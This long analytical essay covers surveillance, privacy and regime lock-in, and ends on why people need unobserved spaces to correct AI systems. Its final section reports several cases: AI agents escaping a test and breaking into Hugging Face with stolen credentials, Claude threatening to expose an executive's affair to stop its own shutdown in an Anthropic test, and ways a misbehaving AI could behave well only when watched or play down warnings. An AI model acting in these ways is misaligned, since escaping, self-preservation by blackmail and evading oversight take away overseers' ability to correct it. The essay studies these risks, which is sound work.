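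Bruce Schneier and Jonathon Penney apply the same argument to AI in a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. They say same-sex relationships and marijuana moved from immoral and illegal, to moral but still illegal, to moral and legal. They argue that these shifts required a counterculture that could experiment and show everyone else that morality can change, and that AI surveillance could prevent such experiments even in private.

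The history supports only part of this argument, because several of the decisive steps were public.

| Step | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Same-sex couples live together while it is illegal | Often friends, seldom police or employers |
| The Mattachine Society, an early gay rights group, forms in Los Angeles in 1950 | Members, who kept their names secret |
| Patrons of the Stonewall Inn in New York fight a police raid in 1969 | Everyone |
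| Police arrest two men in a Houston apartment in 1998, and their case ends sodomy laws nationwide in 2003 | Nobody until the arrest, then everyone |
| People grow, sell and smoke marijuana | Mostly friends and customers |
| A club in San Francisco supplies marijuana to AIDS patients in the early 1990s | Everyone, including the police |
| Colorado and Washington vote to legalise marijuana in 2012 | Everyone |

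The Houston case even depended on the police noticing something, since without an arrest the Supreme Court would have had nothing to decide.

Lighter punishment could have replaced some of the secrecy. In the earlier model of the decision to speak, even someone certain to be caught acts if they value the act more than they dread the punishment. The Netherlands has tolerated small sales of cannabis since the 1970s, so Dutch people could try the drug and their neighbours could judge the results without anyone hiding.

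Gay Americans often had more to fear from exposure than from the legal penalty. In the 1950s, the federal government dismissed employees for being gay whether or not a court had convicted them. A lighter sentence would not have helped someone whose employer or family found out. Marlinspike calls illegal relationships a "necessary precondition" for same-sex marriage. That is plausible, because many voters came to support same-sex marriage after getting to know a gay couple. But Illinois dropped its sodomy law in 1961 as part of a general revision of its criminal code and did not legalise same-sex marriage until 2013, which suggests that a state could repeal a sodomy law without any such change in public opinion.

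Some moral changes spread through public legal experiments rather than unobserved places. Women could not prove that women's suffrage was harmless by voting in secret, but Wyoming Territory gave them the vote in 1869, and other places could see what happened. Monitoring does not prevent such experiments as long as some place is free to pass a different law.

Marlinspike also picks examples whose outcome most readers now approve of. Men who beat their wives relied on privacy too, and progress came partly from making the violence visible. Nobody knows in advance which forbidden practices later generations will accept, which is a good argument for imperfect enforcement of laws against conduct that harms no one else, but a much weaker one when the law protects a victim.

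### A curtain in a phone factory

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) tested what people do when their superiors cannot see them. He studied a plant in southern China that could make about one in 25 of the world's mobile phones, and where managers could see across the whole factory floor. For a month, three Chinese-born students worked on the lines without telling their colleagues about the research. The other workers taught them faster methods and told them to stop using those methods whenever a manager came near. By one student's estimate, a shortcut for applying barcode stickers was at least four times faster than the official method. The workers hid such tricks because explaining them took effort and might get them into trouble.

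Ten months later, Bernstein ran a field experiment on 16 lines making USB data cards, each with a day crew and a night crew. He had planned to make work more visible, but dropped that plan after a worker wondered aloud whether a curtain around the whole line would let them get more done. Instead, he had curtains like those around hospital beds put up around two randomly chosen lines for five months. The factory's computers kept recording every crew's output.

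| | Defect-free units per hour, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 28 crews without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 |
| 4 crews behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |

The effect is the change behind the curtains minus the change elsewhere:

(240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.9 units an hour, or about 11.5 percent

Bernstein's models that adjust for lasting differences between lines give a smaller gain of 14.5 to 16.7 units, or about 7 to 8 percent. A more cautious calculation, which uses only each line's average before and after the curtains were added, gives 21.2 units, with a margin of error of plus or minus about 19. The curtains very probably helped, but the experiment covered too few lines to show by how much.

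Workers sometimes improve just because researchers are paying attention to them. Bernstein argues that this doesn't explain the gain, because the night shift thought the curtains were for the day shift, yet its output rose even more than the day shift's. But crews swapped between days and nights about once a month, so each curtained crew soon became the day shift. The worker who suggested the curtains also seems to have been on one of the chosen lines, so good morale may explain part of the gain.

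Workers gave roughly equal credit to adjusting the line when something went wrong, trying new methods before having to explain them, and being interrupted less. The students counted 16 innovations in the first week. On one line, workers copied the English error messages from their screens and had an engineering manager help translate them, so they could fix simple faults without waiting for help.

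A new method often goes badly the first few times, and a manager who walks past then sees only a worker breaking the rules. Behind the curtain, a crew could fail privately and show the method to others once it worked. Managers could still hold the crew responsible for its output. About a month later, analysts noticed the improvement and managers came to look. An AI camera inside the curtain could have taken away the crew's freedom to fail, even without a manager in sight.

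Political dissent is a harder case. The workers and managers both wanted to make more data cards, but managers have much less reason to put up a curtain for people who want to replace them.

### Room to try out ideas and selves

Some philosophers defend unobserved places for the sake of the people in them, whether or not anyone else benefits. They argue that people are autonomous, or govern their own lives, only if they could have rejected the values they live by. To find out whether they would, people have to try alternatives, such as defending an opinion they only half believe or attending the services of another religion. If someone watching may hold each attempt against them, they will choose the ones that look good. Their values then come to reflect what the watcher expects, even if the watcher never punishes anyone.

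The philosopher Stanley Benn argued in 1971 that secret observation wrongs even people who never discover it, because it makes them act on a false belief about their situation. By this reasoning, a parent who secretly reads a daughter's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out. *We All Should Have Something to Hide* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2021) draws on the political thinker's view that public life requires some hypocrisy. On this view, people need a private world where they can be honest with themselves.

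The weakest step in the argument is the claim that being watched takes over people's values. Villages where everyone knew everyone's business still produced heretics, and many people think more clearly when arguing with a friend than when alone. The measured effects of surveillance reminders were also small. A defender can reply that villagers forget and a young heretic could move to the city, whereas a searchable record lasts and can be read anywhere. People also now try out ideas on chatbots, where the company's software may scan even the first draft.

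The argument justifies letting people wait before they answer for an idea, since a convert can announce a new faith once it is settled. It does not justify protecting someone whose experiments hurt other people.

### Open protest and violent secrets

Civil disobedience looks like a counterexample because protesters want people to see it, since a sit-in can't persuade anyone if nobody notices it. Martin Luther King wrote in 1963 that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty".

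But such campaigns often prepared in private. After police arrested Rosa Parks on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955, the college teacher Jo Ann Robinson spent the night secretly copying tens of thousands of leaflets that called for a boycott. The following year Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, which refused to hand them over. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the NAACP in 1958. Leaders could choose to go to jail while members who might lose their jobs stayed anonymous. Schneier and Penney, in *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech*, cite historians who think that fear of surveillance and reprisals in that period delayed and weakened the civil rights movement but did not stop it.

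Secrecy also protects violent groups. Granovetter's example was a riot that starts with a broken window, and the same arithmetic applies whatever the crowd wants. The sociologists Robert Futrell and Pete Simi found in 2004 that American white power activists kept their movement alive through free spaces, including private homes and music festivals. Members of closed groups also hear little disagreement, which can make their views more extreme.

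In 1928 the Supreme Court let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership list. In the later NAACP case, the Court distinguished the Klan partly by its record of violence. Judges could distinguish the two organisations by what they had done, without listening to every meeting. This approach works less well against a group that has not yet attacked anyone.

### Budapest Pride in 2025

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament restricted assemblies for LGBT rights, according to Human Rights Watch's *Budapest Pride 2025* (2025). People who attended a banned march could be fined up to 200,000 forints, and the law let the police use face recognition to identify them. OPB's *Around 100,000 march in Budapest Pride event in defiance of Hungary's ban* (2025) gives the maximum fine as $586 and reports that the authorities installed extra cameras in the city centre.

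The march on 28 June was the largest Pride in Budapest's history. Organisers estimated the crowd at more than 200,000 and local media at closer to 100,000, while the previous record was 35,000, according to DW. Telex's *Despite ban, Budapest Pride bigger than ever* (2025) quotes an older woman who wore a sign that read "This is my first Pride". She says at least five people told her it was theirs too, and that she came for freedom in general as well as for LGBTQ rights. The ban seems to have given people like her a reason to go.

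The threshold model helps explain why so many others went. The fine was unpleasant but far milder than prison. International IDEA's *Hungary* (2025) reports that the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, reclassified the march as a municipal event to get around the ban. Because the mayor and members of the European Parliament were publicly involved, people could expect a big crowd before they decided whether to join.

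Accounts differ on whether the authorities used face recognition. DW reported that they had used it to identify participants in advance. The police would not tell Telex whether they had used it at the march, and technicians took down the temporary cameras within an hour of its end. The police did not intervene on the day and later announced that they would not prosecute participants, so ordinary marchers were not punished, whatever the cameras had recorded. Fining 100,000 people would also have required a separate case for each person.

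The authorities charged Budapest's mayor for organizing a Pride march, but dropped the charges in June 2026, a month after a new government took office (Lavers, 2026, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*). In October parliament softened the previous government's "child protection law", though *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that human rights advocates still saw decisive gaps.

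The Budapest Pride march is good evidence that the threat of face recognition does not by itself keep people at home. It is much weaker evidence about countries where the penalty is prison, or where software could issue every fine automatically. Nobody knows how many people stayed away because of the cameras. The march was also the city's thirtieth, so it already had organisers, allies and a public that knew about it. People who have not yet found anyone who agrees with them have no such support, and they would have to look for it while being watched.

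## How complete monitoring could make a regime permanent

The marchers in Budapest got a new government in less than a year because Hungary still held elections that the ruling party could lose. A regime that allows no such elections can only end in other ways. Several writers on AI worry that monitoring could block those too and lead to lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that it lasts for a very long time.

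### How repressive regimes have ended

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Because a coup often replaces one dictator with another, these counts of leaders overstate how often coups end a regime, but they suggest that insiders are a greater threat to dictators than the public is.

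| How regimes end | Example | What AI monitoring could remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite split or coup | Army officers overthrow Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | Plotters' chance to sound each other out in secret | The rivalry itself, and insiders who control the monitoring |
| Uprising | Crowds drive out Tunisia's president in 2011 | Private organising, and safety in numbers | The grievances, and sudden crowds that nobody planned |
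| Soldiers refuse orders | A KGB unit declines to storm the Russian parliament in August 1991 | Soldiers' chance to agree beforehand to refuse | Each soldier's own decision not to shoot |
| Succession | Franco dies in 1975, and the heir he chose leads Spain to democracy | Some of an heir's ability to hide reformist views | The ruler's death, and heirs who change their minds once in power |
| Foreign defeat | Allied armies end Nazi rule in 1945 | Resistance networks that help the invader | The invader's army |

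Monitoring helps a regime most early on, while opponents are still looking for one another, as the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021). A government falls when enough of the people with military power coordinate a rebellion, so a totalitarian government tries to stop people from discussing rebellion, and it has to watch its own officials most closely.

As a made-up example, suppose a coup needs 20 people and each has a 5 percent chance of giving it away. The plot's chance of staying secret is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If software that reads officers' messages and listens to their conversations raises each person's chance of exposure to 50 percent, the plot's chance of staying secret falls to about one in a million.

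### How long a regime lasts

Let h be the chance that a regime ends in any given year. If h stays constant, the regime lasts 1/h years on average, and

chance of surviving t years = (1 − h)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of ending | Average life | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Practically never |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
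| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

The argument for lock-in therefore depends on whether monitoring can cut a regime's yearly chance of falling from about 5 percent to 0.1 percent or less, and keep it there.

Cutting the annual risk enough for a regime to last a thousand years is hard because the dangers add up, so nearly all of them would have to be eliminated. Suppose the 5 percent consists of 2 points for coups, including those where soldiers change sides, and 1 point each for uprisings, successions and foreign defeat. If monitoring eliminated uprisings and halved the risk of coups, the regime would still face a 3 percent chance each year of ending and would last 33 years on average. Even if monitoring removed every domestic danger, the 1 percent risk of foreign defeat would limit the average to a century.

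To last, a regime must also keep its annual chance of collapse low. A regime that holds it at 0.1 percent for 50 years and then slips back to 5 percent has only a 7 percent chance of reaching its hundredth year. Occasional crises also reduce the odds of survival. If a ruler dies every 25 years and each death has a 10 percent chance of bringing the regime down, a regime whose annual chance of collapse is otherwise 0.1 percent has a 59 percent chance of surviving a century.

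North Korea's regime has lasted 78 years and passed power from father to son twice, without much help from AI. This is weak evidence that anyone has found a way to make a dictatorship permanent, because if every regime had a 5 percent chance of ending each year, about one in 50 would last that long by luck.

People who expect monitoring to fail can still have reason to worry. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that monitoring lowers a regime's yearly risk of collapse to 0.1 percent and a 90 percent chance that it changes nothing. The regime then has nearly a 10 percent chance of lasting a century, almost all of it from the unlikely case where monitoring works.

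### The main versions of the lock-in argument

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about permanent dictatorship before modern AI existed, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he observes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived and asks whether that was "inherent or accidental". Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao.

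Caplan concludes that how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. The next ruler may not share the founder's zeal, and a regime that shielded its future leaders from foreign ideas would fall dangerously behind freer countries. He therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries to compete with. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. For a regime to have even a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, its chance of ending in any given year would have to be below about 0.07 percent.

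Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) how AI could remove the need for successors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A ruler or institution records its goals in detail. Digital copies with error correction can preserve that record almost perfectly.
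2. AI systems that pursue those goals take over the work of governing. They do not age, and their owners can copy them exactly.
3. The institution keeps earlier versions of these systems and consults them to check that later ones have not drifted from the original goals.
4. If the institution is also much stronger than everyone else, nobody can overthrow it from inside or outside.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about technical possibility, not a forecast. Lasting that long would require AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend, which no company can yet guarantee, and the absence of any serious rival. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, likewise expects that AI could handle succession by carrying a regime's ideology forward, but thinks a single totalitarian power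 is unlikely to dominate the world.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how such a regime might begin. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants. AI that can do those jobs would remove the need. The paper describes three dangers: a leader could deploy AI systems loyal only to that leader, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then adopt, or a small group could get exclusive access to much more capable AI than anyone else has. All three could happen in a democracy.

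In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that autocracies today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. AI has no such limits if its owners do not build them in. He imagines swarms of armed drones that follow every citizen, and an AI that reads billions of conversations, detects disloyalty before it spreads and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, perhaps including people who have never said anything disloyal.

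Amodei also considers a world where several powers have such AI and none can defeat the others. Each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. His scenario, unlike Caplan's, therefore does not need a world government. Amodei has a commercial interest in some of his proposed remedies, since he wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and his company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. He also names AI companies, by implication including his own, among the possible threats.

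### Watching people and forcing them to obey

Surveillance and AI enforcers block different ways of ending a regime. Surveillance covers the steps from sensing to identifying, so the ruler can learn who is planning a strike or a coup, but someone still has to make the arrests. Even a perfect list of strikers is of little use to the ruler if the police sympathise with them.

AI enforcers perform the last step, acting, and never change sides out of pity or fear. Without good surveillance, they could not identify whom to arrest. They could fire on a crowd, but political scientists have found that indiscriminate violence tends to bring more people into the opposition, damage the economy and divide the elite. A larger opposition would be less dangerous to a ruler whose machines never disobey, but that ruler would still need a working economy for as long as people do most of the work.

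A regime with both would have prevented uprisings, most coups and refusals to shoot, but it would still have to trust the people who control the machines. In the earlier example, a coup needed 20 people, and heavy monitoring made it almost impossible to keep secret. If two engineers with the right passwords could turn the enforcers against the ruler, the same monitoring would miss their plot a quarter of the time. AI enforcers would therefore protect the ruler from widespread disobedience but could make betrayal by a few people more dangerous. Hidden loyalties like those Davidson and colleagues describe are an even greater problem, because the plotters might finish their work before anyone starts watching them.

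Surveillance is much further along than autonomous enforcement. Amodei notes that the drones in the war in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. For now, a regime that buys the best monitoring on the market still depends on human police and soldiers, so the available evidence is about surveillance with human enforcers.

### What surveillance has done in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news articles. They also searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts for deals with face-recognition companies and found 28,023 signed by police and other security agencies. One, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system that could cover at least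 30 million people.

Local agencies bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest than before it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. But it would be misleading to compare unrest in places with and without the technology, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. People are more likely to gather outdoors in some conditions than others, and the weather does not depend on what the police have bought. In simplified form, their test is

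unrest = a × W + b × W × S + other factors

W measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and S is the amount of face recognition that security agencies had accumulated by the previous quarter. If the technology suppresses unrest, b should be negative, meaning that good protest weather produces less unrest where these agencies have more face recognition. Beraja and colleagues found this pattern. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, so the result is less likely to reflect only how rich or modern a place was.

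The data used by Beraja and colleagues is limited because news reports miss some unrest and only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. They reply that Chinese censors have mostly left coverage of local unrest alone, and that reports from Radio Free Asia show similar levels of unrest. The larger limitation is that fewer local disturbances do not necessarily make a regime last longer, since most are not about who rules China. Beraja and colleagues also say that AI is not yet the main reason for China's stability.

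They also found that repression improved the technology. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 percent more software products, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. This could help a regime keep its risk low, because its tools improve the more it uses them, and other regimes can buy them.

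In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied what rulers do with the information. A dictator can deter protest by arresting the most determined opponents, whom Xu calls radicals, or by paying for clinics and other public goods that keep everyone else content. Arrests work only if the police can identify the radicals, who have good reason to hide their views.

For example, suppose a county has 100 radicals, each arrest costs 1,000 yuan, and enough public spending to keep the moderates at home costs 1 million. If a share q of the people arrested are really radicals, the police must arrest 100/q people to catch them all. Repression is then cheaper when

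100 × 1,000 / q < 1,000,000, or q > 10 percent

The figures are invented and leave out the anger that wrongful arrests cause, which would raise the break-even point. But they show how better surveillance could lead a ruler to close clinics and hire police.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that China's central government approved in 2001. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes in those still without it. After the system arrived, counties spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. They also held more political prisoners.

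Counties that expected trouble may have got the system first, which would make the system appear to cause more repression than it did. Xu tried to correct for this by matching counties with similar histories, and the results held up. The results suggest that surveillance makes people in dictatorships worse off even if they never protest. It may also weaken the ruler in the long run, because a regime that has stopped spending money to win its citizens' goodwill has less of it to fall back on if the surveillance fails.

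Two further studies differ on how well the effect lasts. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises later work by Xu, which uses an experiment, a national survey and a natural experiment around the 2015 explosion in the port of Tianjin. Xu finds that digital surveillance deters political participation, and predicts that it can expand quickly without much resistance because people find it unintrusive. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow rules more at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. Both results could be right, because following everyday rules is different from staying away from protests. A regime could also respond to the weakening effect by publicly punishing more people.

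### East Germany before and after 1989

Before AI, East Germany came closer than almost any other state to complete monitoring. By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people, roughly one informer for every 87.

Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch measured the lasting effects of Stasi informers in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi operated through district offices, some of which recruited more heavily than others. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, which were similar except in their number of informers per head. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted others and public institutions less. They also earned less, were less likely to be self-employed and were more exposed to unemployment.

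People who distrust strangers are less likely to organise with them, so this kind of surveillance probably weakened the opposition even where it led to no arrests. The study compares places with more and fewer informers, so it cannot show what a country without informers would have been like. It also concerns betrayal by colleagues and friends, which monitoring by software does not involve, so software may damage trust less. That would be better for the people it watches, but it would also give them less reason to resent being watched.

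The Stasi knew a great deal about the regime's opponents but did not save the regime. In June 1989 it estimated that about 2,500 people were active in opposition groups, with a hard core of about 60. On 9 October, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Even if all 2,500 had marched, they would have been less than 4 percent of the crowd. Most of the rest joined only once they saw others marching, as in the threshold model.

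Police, soldiers and factory militias were waiting in the city. But the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order to use force, local party officials joined an appeal for calm, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Nine days later the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker. Tens of thousands of East Germans had already left through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria in September. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

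AI surveillance might have made a difference in early September, when the Leipzig demonstrations drew only about a thousand people. Face recognition could have identified all of them, and the police could have visited each one before the following Monday. By October, the authorities were unwilling to shoot, and more information would not have changed that. Machines that followed orders would have fired if told to, but someone in Berlin would still have had to give the order. East Germany is therefore good evidence that surveillance alone cannot make a regime permanent, but we can learn little from it about surveillance combined with AI enforcers.

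### What frightened people hide from their ruler

Rulers use surveillance to learn what their subjects think, but people who know about it hide their views more carefully. Officials also hide bad news. In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials competed to report impossible harvests, and the state took grain from villages that had little to spare. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

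AI would help with some of this. A model can estimate a harvest from satellite images without asking a frightened official, and it can compare a factory's reported output with its electricity use. It would help less with opinions. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI trained on censored speech may produce the answers autocrats want to hear. If people praise the government whenever they are near a phone, the model will rate them as content. People in the Kazakhstan experiment tended to refuse sensitive questions instead of lying, so a regime might partly get around this problem by counting refusals. But if it punished refusals, it would soon lose that signal too.

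The list of secret dissenters that Amodei describes has the same problem. To check whether the AI had picked the right people, a ruler would need to know what some of them really thought. Arresting them would not reveal this, because people will confess to disloyalty under pressure whether or not they are disloyal. A ruler might trust a badly wrong list and spend years jailing harmless people while missing a conspiracy among officers who sound loyal.

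China shows both the limits and the power of monitoring. Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* describes a tension between the government's push for tighter control and its wish to hear from the public. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi. China's many surveillance cameras had not prevented the protests, and the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. But the police used phone records to track down participants, and the regime was never in serious danger.

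A misled ruler can still survive for a long time. Mao stayed in power for more than a decade after the famine and died in office. The information problem makes regimes govern badly and sometimes leaves them surprised by events, but it does not guarantee that they fall.

### The people who run the system

People have to install the cameras, maintain the software and decide what to do about its alerts, and any of them might leak secrets as Snowden did, sabotage the system or switch sides. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a Chinese system that merges digital technology with grassroots organisations, so the system still relies on large numbers of ordinary people.

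AI is already reducing that number. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese security agencies that had bought more face recognition later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their new recruits had skilled desk jobs. It is also easier for someone at a desk to click on a name than for a soldier to look at the crowd.

The remaining humans may not be much of a safeguard. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, including Flock's plate readers in the United States and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. The Chinese platform combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and police checkpoints to flag supposedly risky people in Xinjiang, according to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues). Sania and colleagues found that human checks often failed because the people using the systems did not follow the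 rules. They selected surveillance, policing or information-control systems with enough public documentation, so the study cannot show how common the failure is. But it is a reason not to assume that an official who reviews a machine's decisions will behave like the soldiers who refused to shoot.

Leaders are harder to replace. A discussion on Econlib suggests that Soviet reform might have taken decades longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had died before reaching power. He rose through a party that watched its members closely, and nobody stopped him. Better monitoring might have revealed his doubts, but only if he already had them and had expressed them somewhere. An AI successor like the one Finnveden and colleagues imagine would remove the uncertainty about a successor's views, but the current ruler would have to hand over power to it, or at least arrange for it to take over. Few dictators have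 been eager to name even a human heir, because an heir gives discontented insiders someone to rally around.

### Rival states

Foreign countries can defeat a regime, shelter its exiles or simply show its people another way to live. Most East Germans could watch West German television. Monitoring affects this route least, since cameras at home do not stop a foreign army. Better censorship can keep out foreign broadcasts, but Caplan's objection still applies, since a regime that shuts out the rest of the world may fall behind it.

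AI could weaken that objection in two ways. First, if AI systems do most of the research, a regime can keep up with its rivals without letting its scientists travel or argue freely. The results of Beraja and colleagues suggest that repression and innovation can already support each other in at least one industry. Second, a state whose AI gets far enough ahead might defeat its rivals outright. Amodei worries about this because each generation of AI can help build the next, which could turn a small lead into a large one.

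A world of several AI-equipped dictatorships would be less stable than the single dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. If AI made it impossible to overthrow a regime from within, but foreign rivals still had a 0.5 percent chance of bringing it down each year, the regime would last 200 years on average and have a 61 percent chance of surviving a century. If those rivals were also dictatorships, its subjects might only exchange one dictatorship for another.

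## Why correcting AI systems may require places AI does not observe

A regime becomes permanent when nobody can get together to remove it. People could have the same trouble with an AI system once it runs in their offices, phones and government departments. Correction of AI systems means people noticing that a system is going wrong, agreeing on it, and changing, restricting or shutting it down. That takes four steps:

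1. Someone notices a fault, such as an engineer who sees a model break out of a test.
2. That person tells others.
3. A group agrees that the fault is real and decides what to do.
4. The group acts through a company, a regulator, a court or a vote.

The steps in correcting an AI system can fail even when nobody is spying on them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that slower testing would put the release schedule at risk, according to a letter by 20 Democrats in Congress reported in Constantin's *OpenAI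 whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). Privacy would not have helped those two employees, because they had already told the right people. Privacy matters more when the AI system, or whoever controls it, can observe a step and respond.

| Step | What a misbehaving AI system could do if it observed the step | What its operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Behave well while that person is looking | Take away the person's access |
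| Telling others | Play down the warning in a summary | Trace who told whom |
| Agreeing | Give each member the most reassuring answer | Lobby the undecided before they meet the rest |
| Acting | Put pressure on whoever has to decide | Cut off its critics, or buy off their leaders |

Most of these responses require an observer that understands what it reads. The essay *What Does Privacy Mean Now?* compares an advertising network to a cat, whose opinion of its owner has no effect, but treats a language model as different because it can deduce much more.

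### Overseers who need to talk in private

When a board discusses sacking its chief executive, it asks the executive to leave the room. Members speak more frankly, and the executive can't prepare an answer to each of them. An AI system that takes the minutes or searches the company's messages can observe a discussion about correcting it unless someone thinks to exclude it.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment shows what could go wrong. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the company's account. Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company, where emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that afternoon. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Models from every major provider Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to take similarly harmful actions.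 Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options and at the time knew of no case outside tests, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen. But Claude needed access to the emails to make the threat, and the same access makes an office assistant useful.

An AI system can also learn about its overseers' plans without observing them in real time, because developers train models on public text that includes discussions of how to test and monitor models. A model that has seen a test may pass it without being safe, even if the model isn't hostile. Overseers can keep some tests unpublished, but then other researchers can't check whether those tests are good.

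Operators could also benefit from reading what users write. If a regulator's staff use an AI company's chatbot to draft questions for that company, the drafts pass through the company's servers, and only a contract or a technical barrier keeps the company from reading them.

This argument supports privacy only while overseers deliberate. If they never explain their decisions, nobody can correct the overseers. A jury deliberates in private, but it hears the evidence and announces its verdict in open court. Overseers could similarly let an AI system answer the charges against it, since it may have information that clears it, and then discuss its answers without it.

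### Employees who report faults

Employees are often the first to see that a model is misbehaving, and their employer usually owns the system they would use to tell anyone. OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news stories about the company's internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model finds files or channels that contain the published facts and shows who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information, says it is unclear whether this has caught any leakers.

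A company could use the same tool to find out who sent a safety warning or who stole a trade secret. An employee can hide among 400 people who had access to a file, but not among five, and only about five people may know about the most serious faults.

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the lawmakers' letter, the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. The researchers said they had never given outsiders confidential information. Korbak was told the reason was communication with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate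 the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job.

There are good reasons not to take sides yet. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a rival or a foreign government would like to have. The firings also followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company reason to worry about spies (*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Free Press Journal, 2026). None of these accounts suggests that AI traced the three researchers.

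The case still matters to people deciding whether to speak up. The researchers wrote that they feared the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employers treat disappearing messages as a sign of guilt, employees can't safely use private channels, even when the encryption works.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for such employees. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk internally, to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the law also requires an internal channel that employees can use anonymously. The company must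 update them every month on its investigation and give officers and directors summaries every quarter. *SB 53* also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests.

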